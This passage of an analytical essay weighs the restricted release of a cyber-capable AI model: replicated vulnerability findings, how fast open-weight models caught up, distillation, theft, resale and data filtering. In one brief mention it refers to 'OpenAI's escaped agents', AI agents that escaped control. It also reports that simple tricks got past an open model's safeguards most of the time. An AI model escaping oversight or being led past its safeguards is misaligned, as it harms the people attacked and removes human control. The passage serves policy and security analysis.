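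| **Botan** (cryptography) | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| **OpenBSD** | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Not found |
| **FFmpeg** (video) | Partial | Partial |
| **wolfSSL** (cryptography) | Partial | Partial |

"Partial" means the model came near the flaw without identifying it. In wolfSSL, for example, the models noticed a missing check but misunderstood what it was for.

Neither company reproduced an attack. Mythos had used the FreeBSD flaw to take full control of a machine by splitting its attack across 15 messages, because the attack was too large for one. None of AISLE's models produced this method, though several produced others that nobody tested. Vidoc did not try to build the attack. So the restriction probably did little to keep attackers from finding flaws, which they could already do with public models and some patience. It may have done more to keep them from turning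 those flaws into working attacks.

### How long the head start lasted

Other people got comparable abilities in stages during 2026.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| **April 7** | Glasswing partners have Mythos Preview |
| **Early May** | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is close behind, with filters for the public and fewer for vetted defenders |
| **June 9** | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with filters |
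| **July** | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks |
| **By mid-September** | Anyone can download GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai |

The May entry comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and the July one from The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. (A US export order took Fable 5 offline for part of June.)

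The last entry matters most, because attackers can use an open-weight model without anyone watching. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), announced that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, and simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. By that account, defenders had a little over five months before such models arrived. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have them within six to 12 months.

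Epoch AI's figures suggest a slightly longer head start. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If Barry counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the comparison point is March at the latest, shortly before Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic may therefore have declared a match a little early.

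Other estimates of the delay are similar. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, but warned that this did not show whether open models could repeat a jump like Mythos Preview's. Lyptus Research had estimated 5.7 months in April, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Five or six months is enough time to write fixes but often too little to install them everywhere. Suppose a partner found a flaw on April 7, the fix took two weeks to write, and it then took six months to reach most of a company's computers. Many of those computers would be vulnerable until late October. On the same schedule, flaws found in June would stay open on some machines until around the end of the year.

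An attacker may be able to use an AI model to exploit flaws that others have already found. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla could reduce this danger by sending fixes to users at the same time as it publishes them.

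### Copying, theft and resale

A restriction also fails if people get around it, for example by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusation came in February, before Mythos Preview, and Z.ai was not one of the three. It is evidence of large-scale copying, but not that anyone copied Mythos. Giving a model to 200 known organisations makes distillation harder than selling it to millions of strangers.

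Thieves can also take the model itself. In 2023 Meta shared the parameters of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's service or large cloud companies and never received its parameters, which makes such a leak less likely. Anthropic's computers remain a target, and the company has conceded that stopping the best national spy agencies is not currently possible.

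Other people resell access. Anthropic described one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so banning a few had little effect.

Cyberattacks increased in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring.

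The timing of the rise in attacks fits the arrival of GLM-5.3, but doesn't prove that this one model caused it. The British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but said the methods were not new. It thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Much of this could have happened without a model as good as Mythos. Giving some organisations a head start does little to help others that neglect basic security.

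### Removing knowledge before training

Developers can also restrict what a model learns. This is attractive for open-weight models because users can remove the refusals a developer trained in, but doing so doesn't give them knowledge the model never had.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could limit a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. They searched the training text for suspicious terms, then used a classifier to choose which of the flagged documents to remove. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on other tasks. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

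The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so one with a search engine might find much of what it had not learned.

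Filtering had a smaller effect in an Anthropic experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). The model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Neither result shows what would happen with a model as large as Mythos, which might infer the missing facts from the rest of its training data.

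In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, using ordinary medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The method worked better as models grew, which is some reason for optimism. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. The medical example also shows what honest users would lose, since a model that knows little about viruses is a poor assistant for someone developing a vaccine.

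Filtering training data may be a weaker safeguard for models that work directly with genetic sequences. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. In *Open-weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues retrained the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting viruses it had not seen, and slightly better than chance at recognising coronavirus mutations that evade immunity. These abilities fall far short of designing a virus, but they show that someone with the missing data can restore part of the capability that filtering removed.

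### Tiered access to biological data

The next step would be to restrict the data. In *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed sorting biological data into levels by how much it could help an AI model learn dangerous skills. Most data would stay open, but researchers would need approval to use a small part of it, such as data linking changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads.

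A system of this kind already exists for one set of protein designs. Companies that make DNA to order check their orders for dangerous sequences, such as the gene for a toxin. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants. Many got past the screening software. After its makers improved it, the software caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

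Publishing the variants would have helped people who improve the screening, but also those who want to evade it. The researchers therefore gave them to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation that checks who is asking for access and why, and releases more sensitive material only to people with a stronger case for seeing it.

This arrangement delays attackers but doesn't stop them permanently. The tools used to make the variants were public, so a skilled person could make more, and an approved researcher could leak the files. It is still worthwhile because the screening companies could use the information immediately, while most other scientists had little need for the exact sequences.

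### Power, scrutiny and marketing

Restricted access favours the organisations the developer lets in. Glasswing began with some of the world's richest companies, while their smaller competitors had to wait. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that decisions about releasing such models should not be left to one company. The government can also limit access. Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations.

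AISLE thinks hiding tools from the people who maintain software makes the software less safe. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made a similar case for open models after using one against OpenAI's escaped agents. He said a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI replied, in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

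Both arguments are partly right. Openness helps defenders who have the staff to use a new tool quickly, as Hugging Face did. Many hospitals have no such staff, and delaying a release by a few months helps them if someone else repairs their software in the meantime. This is a reason to give the makers of widely used software early access, even when that looks like favouring the strong, and to widen access before open models catch up. Anthropic has estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the best tools, but by June it had given access to about 200 organisations. In October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify.

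Outsiders also find it hard to check claims about a model they cannot use. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, but a hash doesn't show that the flaw is real. By November, outside firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed about 17% of its 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. That result is weak evidence about the rest, and Curl's experience suggests that the rest may be much less accurate.

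Restricting a model can protect people and also advertise the product, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is telling customers how good it is. VulnCheck's Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was mostly a publicity campaign, and the exaggerated severity ratings support this suspicion a little. However, Epoch AI and the British government's testers both found a large jump in the ability to build attacks, and neither relied on Anthropic's publicity.

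Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run projects like Glasswing. It could choose partners by how many people depend on their software, let critics test the model under supervision, and publish how many flaws users had patched. It would still need to work quickly, because taking three months to approve a hospital supplier would use up half of the head start.
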